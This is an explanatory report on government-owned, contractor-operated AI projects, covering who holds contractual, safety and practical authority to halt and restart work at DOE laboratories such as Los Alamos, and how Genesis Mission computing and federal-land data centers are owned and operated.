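# Who can halt a government-owned, contractor-operated AI project

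## What is a government-owned, contractor-operated project, and what does stopping one involve?

In a government-owned, contractor-operated (GOCO) project, the government owns the site, buildings and equipment, and a contractor supplies the managers and staff. The United States runs nearly all of its Department of Energy (DOE) laboratories this way, and the Army buys most of its ammunition from plants run the same way. A government project to build a frontier AI model, meaning one at or near the most capable level of its time, could well take this form, and DOE laboratories already do AI computing under it. If a training run went wrong or a finished model behaved dangerously, someone might want to halt the project, and several parties would each hold part of the power to do so.

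### Wartime origins

The government-owned, contractor-operated model dates from the Manhattan Project, the program that built the first atomic bomb. The government asked the University of California to operate the laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico. Sandia National Laboratories' *Sandia's Government Owned/Contractor Operated heritage* says the government owned the site, buildings and equipment, and the university provided the employees and managers. One aim was to recruit scientists, according to the DOE Office of Science's *Management & Operating (M&O) Contracts*. Congress thought the arrangement had worked and continued it in peacetime with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946.

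The Army came to the same arrangement because it lacked factories. Around 1940, only half a dozen American companies had staff who knew how to make explosives, the government had no plants it could readily convert, and private investors had little interest in the business. So the Army built plants at public expense and hired companies to run them. Its first contract went to DuPont for a powder works in Indiana, and it soon hired the Hercules Powder Company to run a plant at Radford, Virginia. Joint Munitions Command's *History of the Ammunition Industrial Base* (2010) counts 84 plants built within a few years, almost all of them run by contractors. Coca-Cola, Quaker Oats and Eastman Kodak all ran military plants. The U.S. Rubber Company had no experience with ammunition, but the Army hired it to run ammunition plants because it knew mass production.

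Radford is still a GOCO plant, one of five that the Army keeps. The Army's reason for keeping them, as GAO's *Army Ammunition* (2022) explains, is that demand for ammunition swings too widely for industry to maintain the capacity on its own. (GAO is the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress.)

At DOE, 16 of the 17 national laboratories are GOCO sites. The department runs them through management and operating contracts, long-term agreements under which one contractor runs a whole laboratory or plant. *National Nuclear Security Administration's Management and Operating Contractors Generally Classified Subcontracts* (DOE Office of Inspector General, 2026) reports that the department uses such contracts to carry out 90 percent of its mission. The arrangement still appeals partly because it helps with recruitment. *Federally Funded Research and Development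 Centers (FFRDCs)* (Gallo, 2026), a survey of the 41 contractor-run research centers that federal agencies sponsor, notes that many federal restrictions on pay and hiring do not apply to contractors. This would presumably matter even more for an AI project, which would have to hire from companies that pay far above the civil service.

### The two alternatives

At a government-operated site, federal employees do the work. The National Energy Technology Laboratory, which specializes in coal, natural gas and oil, is the only DOE laboratory run this way. A manager there can order a subordinate to end an experiment without going through a contract.

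At a contractor-owned plant, the company also owns the equipment, and the government is only a customer. Between the world wars, DuPont ran the country's only TNT plant at a low rate to preserve the equipment and know-how. A customer in the Army's position could cancel its orders, but DuPont decided whether the plant ran. Most frontier AI is closer to this arrangement than to the other two, because a company controls the model and agencies pay to use it.

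The government can block access to a government-owned, contractor-operated (GOCO) site because it owns the site, but the people who know how to shut the equipment down safely work for the contractor.

Mixed forms also exist. *Army accelerates sweeping transformation across the organic industrial base* (Gully, 2026) reports that the Army conditionally awarded long leases in 2026 to four companies that are to design, finance, build and operate mineral-processing plants on Army land. The government may own only the land at these sites. An AI data center on federal land could raise the same question of what the government owns, and the answer would determine what it has the right to switch off as owner and what it can control only through its rights as landlord.

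### The parties at Los Alamos

DOE is the sponsoring department. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a separately organized agency within DOE, is responsible for the nuclear weapons stockpile and the laboratories that support it, including Los Alamos. The manager of NNSA's field office in Los Alamos is the contractor's main contact on operations and policy.

A different official, the contracting officer, handles contractual matters and has the authority to sign, change and enforce the contract. Under the laboratory's contract, which begins with NNSA's *Solicitation, Offer and Award* (2017), only a contracting officer may change a term, waive a requirement or accept work that falls short of the requirements. If the contracting officer's technical representative asks for something the contractor thinks is outside the contract, the contractor must report the request and wait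 for a formal change before acting on it. A senior official without contracting authority may therefore have less power over a given piece of work than a contracting officer several grades below.

The operating contractor is Triad National Security, LLC, whose president is also the laboratory's director. NNSA awarded Triad the contract in June 2018 (NNSA, 2018), and the term now runs to 31 October 2028, according to Texas A&M University System's *Feds Extend Management Contract for Los Alamos National Lab*.

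Triad's three parent organizations are the University of California, the Texas A&M University System and Battelle Memorial Institute, a nonprofit research organization. They guarantee Triad's performance and are jointly and severally liable for it, so the government could in principle pursue any one of them for the full amount owed. Triad needs the contracting officer's written approval to replace any of them. The contract also identifies a single corporate official, ranking above the laboratory's director, whom the government can hold accountable. In the version current in January 2026, that official is the chief financial officer of Texas A&M.

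A halt at a large site also has to reach subcontractors, whose many workers are employed by neither the government nor the main contractor. NNSA's award notice listed six firms that would support Triad, including Fluor Federal Services and a unit of the shipbuilder Huntington Ingalls. Across DOE's management and operating contracts, subcontracts made up about 30 to 50 percent of the contractors' total costs in fiscal year 2015, according to GAO's *Department of Energy* (2016).

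The government pays the contractor through cost reimbursement. It repays allowable costs whether or not the work is finished, plus a fee that may be fixed in advance or depend on performance.

At Los Alamos the fee is much smaller than the cost of the work. The government had committed $32.1 billion to the contract from 2018 through the end of January 2026. Triad's available fee for the second of its five option years was $50.8 million, a little over 2 percent of the $2.2 billion estimated cost of the laboratory's main work. Of that fee, $28.5 million was award fee, which NNSA grants or withholds after judging the year's performance.

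### Four questions about the power to stop

"Who can stop it?" sounds like one question. At a GOCO site it is at least four, and they can have four different answers.

At Los Alamos, the contracting officer has the authority to suspend any part of the work by written order, and any federal or contractor employee may call a stop when there is imminent danger.

Physically stopping a project depends mostly on the contractor, because the contractor employs most of the staff. Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2022) reports that the Army's Lake City ammunition plant in Missouri had one military officer, 33 government civilians and about 1,890 contractor staff that year. Those 34 people could order a shutdown, but they probably couldn't shut down the production lines in good order without the contractor's staff. On a computing cluster, the number of staff would matter less than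 who had administrator access, and those people would probably also work for the contractor.

The government bears most of the cost of a halt because it reimburses the contractor's costs, and a halted laboratory still has to pay salaries and look after hazardous equipment. The contractor mainly risks its fee, if the halt makes it miss a goal on which NNSA will judge it. The fee is small next to the budget, but it may be most of what the contractor hopes to earn from the site.

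The person with authority to restart the project decides how long a halt lasts. If that person is also responsible for keeping the project on schedule, the halt may be short.

A contracting officer can have full authority to stop a process without knowing how to shut it down. The technician next to her may be able to shut it down in seconds but have no say in when it restarts. A rule that settles only one of the four questions can therefore seem to provide a way to stop the project when it doesn't.

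### What exactly stops

The answers also depend on whether someone is trying to stop a single task, a facility, a whole contract or one person's access. Each of these has a rough counterpart in an AI project.

| Object of the halt | At a laboratory | In an AI project | What may carry on |
|---|---|---|---|
| One task | An experiment or procedure | A training run | Other work on the same equipment |
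| A facility | A building and all the work in it | A computing cluster | The same work at another site |
| A whole contract | The operator's right to run the site | A deployed model, if one supplier runs it under contract | The work itself, under a new operator |
| A person's access | A security clearance or site badge | Access to the model's weights | Everyone else's work |

Ending a contract may stop very little work, even though it looks like the most drastic of these measures. The trade publication Exchange Monitor reported that NNSA canceled the Los Alamos contract of Triad's predecessor, Los Alamos National Security, after a series of safety and management mishaps, although options could have kept the contract in place until 2026. The laboratory kept operating under Triad, which took over its predecessor's subcontracts, permits and regulatory obligations. The University of California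 was a partner in both companies. The work is meant to continue when the government removes an operator, and federal procurement rules list the need for continuity, and for an orderly handover between contractors, among the characteristics of a management and operating contract.

The AI counterparts all differ from laboratory work because a model shut down in one place can still be running in another, unlike a plutonium building. A model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, are a file, and anyone with a copy and suitable computers can run the model. Stopping a training run is the simplest case and the easiest to reverse, since developers save copies of the model during training and can resume from the latest one. Closing a cluster stops everything on it but does not affect copies kept elsewhere. Halting a deployed model requires cutting off every server that answers its users, perhaps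 in the data centers of several agencies. Canceling the supplier's contract may achieve nothing if the customer already has the weights. Withdrawing a person's access to the weights works only if that person has not already copied them.

### One department in three roles

In a GOCO AI project, a single department would want the model, own the computers and judge whether the work was safe enough to continue. DOE's laboratories already work this way. According to the DOE Office of Science, the government sets the research objectives and maintains the controls that ensure security, safety and the prudent use of public funds, while the contractor handles daily operations.

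Combining the three roles has some advantages. A department that owns a cluster can close it without first persuading a company to give up its property. The department also already has a right of access to the site, whereas a separate regulator would have to learn what was happening inside a secret project before it could act. The worry is that the department may not want to halt the project, because the officials who most want the model finished would answer to the same secretary as those who might have to stop it.

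Defenders of the model say that the contractor serves as a check on the department. Sandia National Laboratories, describing its own arrangement, maintains that scientists who work for a contractor are largely insulated from political pressure and can speak out as honest brokers. But six NNSA employees wrote in a September 2022 report that the nuclear weapons sites get no "lasting benefit" from the contractors' parent companies, whose interests may conflict with national security. They attributed the conflict to the annual fee, which a contractor earns by completing a list that the agency writes, according to Defense Daily's *Ditch Award Fees For Prime Contractors; M&O Parent Cos. of Little Help*. The parent companies also do a lot of other business with the department. Physics Today's *UC hangs on to the Los Alamos contract* (2018) noted that Battelle already helped to manage five national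 laboratories when it won its share of Los Alamos, and an organization in that position has reasons to avoid a quarrel with its largest customer.

DOE gets much of its information about the work from the contractor. At its nuclear waste cleanup sites, its policy is to rely on information from the contractors' own performance-monitoring systems when deciding how to direct its oversight. GAO reported that an independent review in 2024 found that contractors at these sites had managed problems inadequately and compromised safety. Waste cleanup is very different from AI research, but this dependence would probably be greater in an AI project, where few people outside the contractor would understand the system well enough to know that it needed stopping.

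## Which government AI projects are built this way today?

GOCO laboratories already run AI models that companies developed, and they are installing large computers for AI. But as of December 2026, none of them is publicly known to train a frontier model. DOE leads the Genesis Mission, a program that applies AI to scientific research. Separately, it is leasing federal land to companies for private data centers, where it would have much less control over the work.

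### The Genesis Mission

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order on 24 November 2025 (White House, *Launching the Genesis Mission*, 2025). Its purpose is to speed up science in general, though he compared it to the Manhattan Project. The Secretary of Energy must build and operate an American Science and Security Platform, meant to connect the laboratories' supercomputers and secure cloud computing with federal scientific datasets. Researchers would use it to train models for particular scientific fields and to build AI agents that can test hypotheses and automate research. Trump gave the department 270 days, until 21 August 2026, to try to show a first version working on at least one scientific challenge.

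Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, provides "general leadership" for the Genesis Mission, while Energy Secretary Chris Wright is responsible for carrying it out, according to Tech Policy Press in *Trump Executive Order Launches AI Genesis Mission*. Darío Gil, the under secretary for science, leads the mission within DOE. Gil has rejected reports that his office is diverting research funds to the mission, according to Zhang (2026) in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*.

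The order gives none of these officials the specific job of deciding when to stop a project. It requires secure computing, vetting of users and compliance with export controls. DOE must also report to the president every year on the platform's capabilities, users, partnerships and scientific results, but the report need not cover accidents or dangerous model behavior. The order leaves the department's existing legal powers unchanged. An official who wanted to halt a Genesis project at a laboratory would therefore have to rely on the laboratory's ordinary contract or any special terms DOE had attached to the project.

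An executive order cannot provide new funding, as the legal research institute LawAI pointed out, so the mission depends on Congress, other agencies and companies. Federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion by July 2026, according to *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026). DOE's main call for research projects was much smaller, at $293 million.

That call produced 278 projects, which DOE announced in July. Universities lead 168 of them, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofits 4, according to the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026). The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) reports that the first-year total had reached 297 by October, including 12 second-phase awards worth a combined $159 million.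 The laboratories lead less than a third of the July projects, but all the teams can use laboratory supercomputers. A laboratory could presumably cut off a university team's computing time, but the team might carry on with its own machines.

The projects in this work, which DOE now calls "Super Intelligence" for science, are narrower than the name suggests. One team is enlarging a database of RNA structures, and another is building a simulation of a fusion device. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory leads a project whose AI is meant to design particle accelerators and run them autonomously, which is closer to the hazards laboratories already plan for. Someone halting that project might have to shut down an accelerator safely as well as the model controlling it.

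Companies supply many of the tools. Eleven partners had committed $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits by October 2026, according to *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits* (Wilkinson, 2026). Nvidia promised $1 billion, AMD $500 million and OpenAI $200 million, and Anthropic and Google also contributed. These are products and services, so DOE can't spend the money as it likes. This also affects who can stop the work, because a researcher with computing credits is probably using a company's machines, which the company could switch off but DOE could not.

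### What clause H.46 regulates

DOE adds special terms for Genesis projects to the laboratories' contracts. *Clause H.46* (July 2026) is the version for Fermilab, the particle physics laboratory near Chicago. It applies only to projects from the $293 million funding call, and Fermilab must pass the terms on to its subcontractors.

Most of the clause is about who may use data and models. DOE defines an "AI artifact" to include a model's code, weights and outputs. On proprietary projects, the partners normally have to agree how to divide the rights in these artifacts before they start work. The government gets a permanent license to the data that a project delivers, but the clause doesn't settle in advance who owns the weights, so ownership may differ between projects.

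DOE is stricter about foreign access. A team on a proprietary project needs DOE's written approval to share unpublished data with organizations owned or controlled by a government or entity in China, Russia, North Korea, Iran or Belarus. A similar restriction covers organizations under other foreign control for two years after the project ends. Neither restriction applies to free public licenses, such as an open-source release. A team might therefore need permission to license its model to a British company but not to release it publicly under a free license.

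The clause gives DOE some ways to interrupt a project. If DOE finds a risk of undue foreign influence, it can exclude a person, restrict access to data or reduce the project's scope. If it can't reduce a significant risk enough, it can withhold payment or terminate the agreement, and the participants cannot appeal its review decision. Access also ends immediately if a rights holder gets into serious financial trouble and DOE sees an unmanageable risk that data will reach a country of concern. DOE also has a general right to terminate an award, and the clause sets no conditions on that right.

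H.46 has no provision for halting AI work because a model is dangerous. It doesn't require a team to test a model for dangerous behavior before running it, or to report such behavior afterward. DOE could presumably terminate an award for a safety reason, but that would mainly end the funding. A university or company that already had the weights could keep running the model unless another agreement prevented it. DOE still has some authority over work at Fermilab, because the rest of the laboratory's contract applies there. But although DOE wrote detailed terms for AI projects in 2026, it left AI safety to its older, general rules.

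### AI computers at the laboratories

The Department of Energy (DOE) has traditionally bought a supercomputer through a competition and had the laboratory's contractor run it. It is buying Discovery this way for Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) will build the machine with AMD chips, and it should arrive in 2028, according to DOE's *Energy Department Announces New Public-Private Partnership Model, Two Supercomputers* (2025). The government will presumably own everything except the models that researchers bring, and a contractor will operate the machine, which is the usual government-owned, contractor-operated (GOCO) arrangement.

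Lux, a second AMD machine at Oak Ridge, differs in that DOE and its private partners both invest in it and share its computing power. The arrangement is meant to deliver a new supercomputer in months instead of years, and Lux was due in early 2026. When DOE announced Lux, it did not say who would own the chips or how the partners would divide their use. If the project were halted, a company that had paid for part of the machine might object to losing its share or want compensation.

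The same uncertainty exists on a larger scale at Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, where Nvidia and Oracle are DOE's partners in two machines, Equinox and Solstice. Equinox is to have 10,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips and was due in 2026. Solstice is to have 100,000, which would make it the largest AI supercomputer at any DOE laboratory, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle* (2025). Nvidia has said the partnership model for Solstice includes industry investments and uses. DOE's announcement does not specify either company's role as an investor or user, or who owns the chips.

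In August 2025, NNSA announced that Venado, a government supercomputer at Los Alamos, was running OpenAI's o-series reasoning models on a classified network (NNSA, 2025). Researchers from Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia share the machine, and their work includes studying how plutonium ages. Since the models run on Venado's own chips, there must be a copy of the weights at the laboratory. NNSA did not say who holds that copy or whether OpenAI keeps any technical control over it.

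The contractor's staff can presumably stop the models by shutting down the software on Venado. Because Venado is on a classified network, OpenAI may be unable to do the same from outside, even though it trained the models. It could refuse to supply the next version, but the laboratory might still be able to run the one it already had.

Los Alamos is to get two more machines, Mission and Vision, which HPE will build with Nvidia chips, according to NNSA (2026).

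### Private data centers on federal land

DOE is also offering land for data centers that companies will finance. In April 2025 it identified 16 possible sites, and it later chose four: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. Plans for the four have since diverged, and a fifth site, Portsmouth in Ohio, now has the largest project.

The Department of Energy is leasing land at Portsmouth, a former uranium enrichment plant, to an affiliate of SB Energy, a SoftBank subsidiary. SB Energy will build, own and operate the data center, and OpenAI will be the customer under a 20-year lease, though Axios gave the term as 10 years. The campus will have 8 gigawatts of computing capacity, part of it on private land, and Nvidia will be the only chip supplier, according to Axios' *OpenAI announces massive data center in Ohio with Nvidia guarantee* (2026).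 OpenAI expects the first 800 megawatts in 2028.

The government will eventually own the new gas power plant at Portsmouth, according to Bisnow's *OpenAI Reportedly In Talks For $500B Data Center Campus On Federal Land*. Ownership could in principle give it a crude way to stop the computing. But the new power plants will be connected to the grid, so shutting down the government's plant might not cut off the data center and could take electricity from other customers.

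At Paducah, also a former enrichment plant, DOE chose the investment firm Brookfield to develop and operate a 1.8-gigawatt campus. NextEra Energy will build and own the energy infrastructure, and construction should finish in 2031, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026). DOE did not name the companies that will use the computers.

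The Savannah River project is less advanced. In July 2026 NNSA chose the engineering contractor Amentum to negotiate a phased lease for a 1-gigawatt data center, as World Nuclear News reported in *Amentum selected for Savannah River AI project* (2026). For Idaho, DOE asked for applications in September 2025 and expected to announce a selection that December, according to Mondaq's *DOE Opportunity to Lease INL Land for AI Data Centers*. DOE wanted projects that would be viable without direct government funding, though applicants could offer to provide DOE with computing.

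DOE received proposals for private data-center campuses at Oak Ridge but is turning them down for now. A department spokesman told Pounds (*DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge*) that DOE would focus on signing leases at Portsmouth and Paducah but had not ruled out Oak Ridge. The decision does not apply to Discovery and Lux, which are separate projects.

DOE is the landlord on all this land. It can enforce the terms of a lease, and it could include a right to suspend computing among them. Without such a term, owning the land would give DOE little say over a tenant's training run, though federal officials might have other powers over the tenant.

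### Who owns and operates each part

In the table, "not stated" means the parties did not give the information when they announced the project, and "presumably" marks an inference from the type of arrangement. Oak Ridge's private campuses are not included because DOE is not currently pursuing them.

| Project | Land | Building | Chips | Model weights | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery (Oak Ridge) | Government | Government | Presumably government | Varies by project | Laboratory contractor |
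| Lux (Oak Ridge) | Government | Presumably government | Not stated; public and private investment | Varies by project | Presumably laboratory contractor |
| Equinox and Solstice (Argonne) | Government | Presumably government | Not stated; public and private investment | Varies by project | Presumably laboratory contractor |
| Venado (Los Alamos) | Government | Government | Presumably government | OpenAI's models; holder of the copy not stated | Laboratory contractor |
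| Portsmouth campus | Government and private | SB Energy | Not stated; Nvidia supplies them | Presumably OpenAI | SB Energy |
| Paducah campus | Government | Presumably Brookfield | Not stated | Not stated | Brookfield |
| Savannah River campus | Government | Under negotiation | Not stated | Not stated | Presumably Amentum and partners |
| Idaho campus | Government | Private developer | Not stated | Not stated | Private developer |

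Discovery and Venado are the clearest GOCO cases, though a company supplies the models on Venado. The shared machines are harder to classify until DOE publishes more about their ownership. The private campuses are not GOCO projects, even though they are on DOE land and some are next to GOCO facilities.

### Does any GOCO project train frontier models?

As of December 2026, no GOCO project is publicly known to train a frontier model, though a classified one could be doing so. Venado runs models that OpenAI had already trained, and the Genesis teams are mostly working on tools for particular sciences.

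Argonne is the most likely place for this to change. DOE has said that researchers will use Equinox and Solstice to "develop and train new frontier models" for open science, and the hardware looks sufficient. California's AI safety law counts a model as a frontier model if it was trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A Blackwell chip can perform roughly 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second in a number format commonly used for training. At 40 percent of that speed, Solstice's 100,000 chips would reach the threshold in about two weeks, and Equinox would reach it in about five months.

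This isn't likely to happen soon, even with enough chips. Argonne is preparing thousands of researchers to use the two machines, and a single training run that took over Solstice for weeks would delay many of them. The laboratory would also need people who know how to train such models, and most of them work for AI companies. A joint project with a company would provide those people, but the company might want to keep the model's weights.

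The Department of Energy (DOE) launched a Genesis Open Models Initiative in August 2026, according to its *The Genesis Mission* (2025). If Argonne trained a frontier model for open science and published the weights, shutting down DOE's computers would no longer stop the model.

### The argument over going further

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at least as capable as people at all kinds of intellectual work. It recommended that Congress give the executive branch multiyear contracting authority and money for leading AI, cloud and data center companies. These companies could have kept the computers and the model weights and received public money under contract, making the government a very large customer. The program therefore would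 not have required a government laboratory, despite the comparison to the Manhattan Project.

Nationalization would change the ownership. The journalist Spencer Ackerman argued for it in October 2026. That year, the Pentagon and Anthropic were in court over the limits the company wanted on military uses of its models. Adam Thierer, a technology policy analyst, had argued against nationalization in June.

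Public ownership would make a halt easier in two ways besides the right to close a cluster. The government could forgo a model's revenue more easily than a company that needed to repay its investors. Congress could also attach conditions to the project's budget, which it can't do with a company's private funds.

The main drawback of public ownership is that it would remove a private company's ability to decline to build something for the government, or to withdraw a model over the government's objections. The government might also be slower to admit a dangerous failure in its own secret program than in someone else's product.

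The practical effect of a government takeover would depend on how the government ran what it had taken over. It would need the engineers who built the models, and it might keep them on through a contractor, perhaps the same company under a new agreement. The project would then be government-owned and contractor-operated (GOCO), and the government would depend on the contractor's staff, as is usual in such projects.

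## Who may order a halt at a national laboratory, and who may restart the work?

A contracting officer can stop work at Los Alamos for any reason. No other government official has authority that broad, but any federal or contractor employee can stop work there that is imminently dangerous. The contracting officer usually also decides when halted work restarts, though in a nuclear building other federal officials may have to approve the restart as well. If the laboratory's director ordered the halt, the government may have no say in ending it.

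### The general stop-work order

The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) is the government's general rulebook for purchasing. Its standard clause *Stop-Work Order* (1989) lets a contracting officer order a contractor in writing, at any time, to stop all or part of the work for 90 days. The officer doesn't need to give a reason, so the order can follow a budget dispute or a change of policy as well as an accident. The officer must label the document as a stop-work order under this clause, so an email that merely demands a halt probably wouldn't count. The contractor must obey immediately and keep its costs down during the halt.

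Before the 90 days are over, the contracting officer must cancel the order or terminate the work it covers. She can extend the halt only if the contractor agrees. If she does nothing, the order expires and the contractor must resume work. It is less clear whether she could issue a second order when the first expires, and a contractor would probably object that this made the time limit meaningless.

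FAR's *Contract clauses* lets the contracting officer decide whether to include the stop-work clause in a negotiated contract. A cost-reimbursement contract that includes the clause must use a version called Alternate I, as the Los Alamos contract does. Under FAR's wording of Alternate I, if the order makes the work slower or more expensive, the contractor can get an "equitable adjustment" of the schedule, the estimated cost, the fee or a combination of these. The contractor normally has 30 days after the halt ends to ask for one. Even if the government then terminates the work because the contractor defaulted, it must allow the reasonable costs of the halt.

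Even a senior official in Washington who wanted to suspend a project over its cost or purpose would need a contracting officer to sign the order.

### The safety clause

The Department of Energy Acquisition Regulation (DEAR), DOE's supplement to the FAR, prescribes a safety clause for management and operating contracts. Most of the clause, *Integration of environment, safety, and health into work planning and execution* (2000), is about planning. The contractor must analyze the hazards of a job before starting it, put controls in place and agree with DOE on the conditions for operating. It must also document how it does this in a safety management system, which it submits to the contracting officer for approval.

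Under paragraph (g), the contracting officer may stop work if the contractor has failed to correct a breach of the safety requirements, or if something the contractor did or failed to do is causing substantial harm or imminent danger to the environment or to the health and safety of employees or the public. A contractor that kept skipping a required inspection could therefore face a halt before anyone was in danger.

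The work may resume "at the discretion of the Contracting Officer," who has no deadline for deciding. The contractor can't claim extra time, additional fee or damages because of the halt. It can presumably still recover its ordinary costs, such as salaries, because paragraph (g) doesn't exclude them.

The contractor must put a similar clause in subcontracts for complex or hazardous work at sites that DOE owns or leases. The contractor can then stop a subcontractor's work on the same grounds.

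### Stops by employees

Clause F-2 of NNSA's contract with Triad for Los Alamos requires Triad to immediately stop any activity that is imminently dangerous to the life or health of workers, to the public or to the environment. Any federal or contractor employee may instruct Triad to stop such an activity, including an inspector visiting from another federal agency. Triad must tell its employees that they have this power and include the clause in every subcontract for work at the site. The Department of Energy's contract for Sandia National Laboratories has an almost identical clause.

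Nearly everyone on site can order a halt, but only in a few situations. An employee who thought a project was wasteful, or that its results might be misused in ten years, could not halt it under F-2.

Brookhaven National Laboratory, a DOE laboratory in New York, has a narrower rule. Clause F.4 of its contract, *Stop Work and Shutdown Authority*, lets any DOE employee use the stop in the DEAR safety clause if the contractor is causing substantial harm or imminent danger. Only the contracting officer may halt work for other reasons, under the general clause reproduced in the contract's *Stop Work Order*. F.4 doesn't extend the power to employees of other agencies or to the contractor's own workers, who have a separate right under federal regulations.

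| Type of halt | Who may call it | Grounds | Who decides on restart | What the contractor may claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General stop-work order | Contracting officer | None needed | Contracting officer, but work resumes if the order expires | More time, cost or fee |
| Safety clause | Contracting officer | Uncorrected breach, substantial harm or imminent danger | Contracting officer, with no deadline | No extra time, fee or damages |
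| Los Alamos F-2 | Any federal or contractor employee | Imminent danger | Depends on the written order that follows | Depends on the same order |
| Brookhaven F.4 | Any DOE employee | Substantial harm or imminent danger | Contracting officer, with no deadline | No extra time, fee or damages |

### Which clause applies after an employee's stop?

At Los Alamos, someone must contact the contracting officer immediately after an employee's stop so that she can issue a written order. F-2 refers her to the general FAR clause for this, and not to the safety clause. (It places the FAR clause in Section I of the contract, though it is actually in Section F. The Sandia contract has the right reference.)

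Read literally, F-2 entitles Triad to ask for more time and a larger fee when Triad's carelessness endangers a worker, the worker calls a stop, and an order follows. This is odd, because Triad could have claimed neither if the contracting officer had spotted the same danger and used the safety clause.

The difference matters even more for restart. An order under the FAR clause expires after 90 days, and Triad must then resume work, but under the safety clause the work stays stopped until the contracting officer allows it to continue.

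The clauses could be reconciled according to who caused the danger, although F-2 does not make that distinction and refers to the FAR clause in every case. The contracting officer can use the safety clause for imminent danger only if the contractor's own acts or omissions caused it, whereas F-2 covers danger from any source. A wildfire or a faulty government-supplied part could make an experiment dangerous through no fault of Triad's, and it would be reasonable to compensate Triad for that halt.

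A better argument is that F-2 leaves the contracting officer a choice. She must be told about the stop so that a written order "can be issued," but F-2 doesn't require her to issue one. It also doesn't take away her power under the safety clause, so she could use that clause instead when Triad was at fault. Triad might reply that F-2 is the more specific rule and mentions only the FAR clause. Triad's claim would be stronger if she had already issued a FAR order, because the FAR clause requires an adjustment when an order raises the contractor's costs. Her choice of clause could therefore affect both Triad's fee and the length of the halt.

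Triad couldn't return to a dangerous process on the 91st day, because its duty under F-2 to cease imminently dangerous activity has no time limit. But once the order had expired, Triad itself would judge whether the danger had passed, unless the contracting officer stepped in again.

The employee who calls the stop doesn't have to think about any of this.

### The laboratory director

A laboratory director can also pause work without asking the government. The director manages the contractor's staff, and the DEAR safety clause makes the contractor's managers responsible for protecting workers, the public and the environment. A director could pause one experiment or most of a laboratory for a reason well short of imminent danger, such as a series of minor accidents.

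If no contracting officer has issued an order, a laboratory director who pauses work can normally also decide when to restart it. The contractor has no automatic right to a new schedule after such a pause. But a director who expects the government to intervene still has a reason to pause the work first, because the laboratory then keeps control of the restart.

The director can't use a pause to avoid work the laboratory has agreed to do. If he halted a weapons project because he disapproved of it, the contractor would be refusing to perform its contract, and the government could eventually terminate it for default.

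### Workers' rights under federal regulations

Workers also have rights under DOE's worker safety regulation, 10 CFR 851, regardless of how their laboratory's contract is worded. Congress ordered DOE in 2002 to write safety rules for contractors with nuclear indemnity agreements, and DOE issued the rules in 2006, according to the Department of Energy's *Worker Safety and Health Requirements To Support Reform of Nuclear Reactor Testing* (2026).

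Section 851.20 of the regulation allows a worker to decline a task if he reasonably believes that it poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical harm and that there isn't time to go through the normal channels. He may also stop work when he discovers that employees are exposed to imminently dangerous conditions or other serious hazards. The contractor may not retaliate. The worker must exercise the stop-work right responsibly and follow the procedures in the contractor's safety program, so the contractor has some influence over how the right works.

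The regulation protects people at work, while an employee can use F-2 even when only the public or the environment is in danger. But the regulation also covers "other serious hazards", which may include some that are not imminent and that F-2 therefore does not cover. Workers at Brookhaven have the rights in the regulation even though F.4 gives them none.

If a contractor violates the regulation, DOE can impose a civil penalty or cut the contractor's fee, but not both for the same violation.

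### The safety basis

In buildings with enough radioactive material to count as nuclear facilities, another regulation, 10 CFR 830, also requires the contractor to get DOE's approval of a safety basis. In this document, the contractor must analyze what could go wrong in the building and specify the controls that will prevent it or limit the damage. A control might be a limit on the amount of plutonium in a room, or a rule that the ventilation must be running before anyone opens a container.

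The contractor must keep the work within these limits. If it discovers that the analysis may be wrong or incomplete, it must put the facility in a safe condition and notify DOE. It must then send DOE an evaluation before lifting any restrictions. Work can stop without a stop-work order because the contractor no longer has an adequate basis for operating.

If the contractor needs to change the safety analysis or its controls in a way that requires approval, it can't resume the affected work until the DOE official who approves the safety basis agrees. That official may be someone other than the contracting officer, whose permission to resume doesn't replace the safety official's approval.

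Most laboratory buildings, including ordinary computing centers, don't hold enough radioactive material to need a nuclear safety basis.

### Readiness reviews

After some shutdowns, DOE requires proof that a nuclear facility is ready to restart. The main rules, which DOE wrote in 2010 as Order 425.1D, cover new facilities and restarts after events such as a major modification, a long shutdown or a shutdown that a DOE official ordered for safety reasons.

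The contractor's team first checks whether the equipment works, the procedures are correct and the staff can follow them, partly by watching the staff operate the equipment and run emergency drills. After the contractor declares itself ready, a federal team does its own review. The reviewers separate the problems that the contractor must fix before startup from those that can wait. A designated official, the startup authorization authority, then decides whether the facility may operate.

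The 2010 order requires a full operational readiness review for the riskier cases, and that review may take months to prepare for and complete. A smaller readiness assessment is enough for other cases, and a pause of a few hours would normally need neither.

The senior members of the federal team should normally come from outside the office that manages the work. This reduces the pressure they feel from the project's deadlines, but they may still work for the same department.

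### What changed in 2025 and 2026

Both the procurement rules and DOE's safety directives went through major rewrites in this period. The power to stop work stayed almost the same, but DOE loosened some related rules.

President Trump ordered a simplification of the FAR in April 2025. *FAR Class Deviation for FAR Part 42* (Koses, 2025) describes the resulting changes to the part that covers stop-work orders. The drafters shortened the instructions to contracting officers and moved them from subpart 42.13 to 42.10. They did not change the stop-work clause. The only contract clause they changed in that part covers penalties for unallowable costs. DOE adopted the new text on 23 December 2025 through its *PF 2026-15 Class Deviation to Adopt Revolutionary FAR Overhaul (RFO) Part 42* (2025).

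DOE is also rewriting its own procurement rules, one part at a time. In June 2026 it revised Part 950, on extraordinary contractual actions (Department of Energy, 2026). It doesn't appear to have published a similar revision of Part 970, which contains the safety clause.

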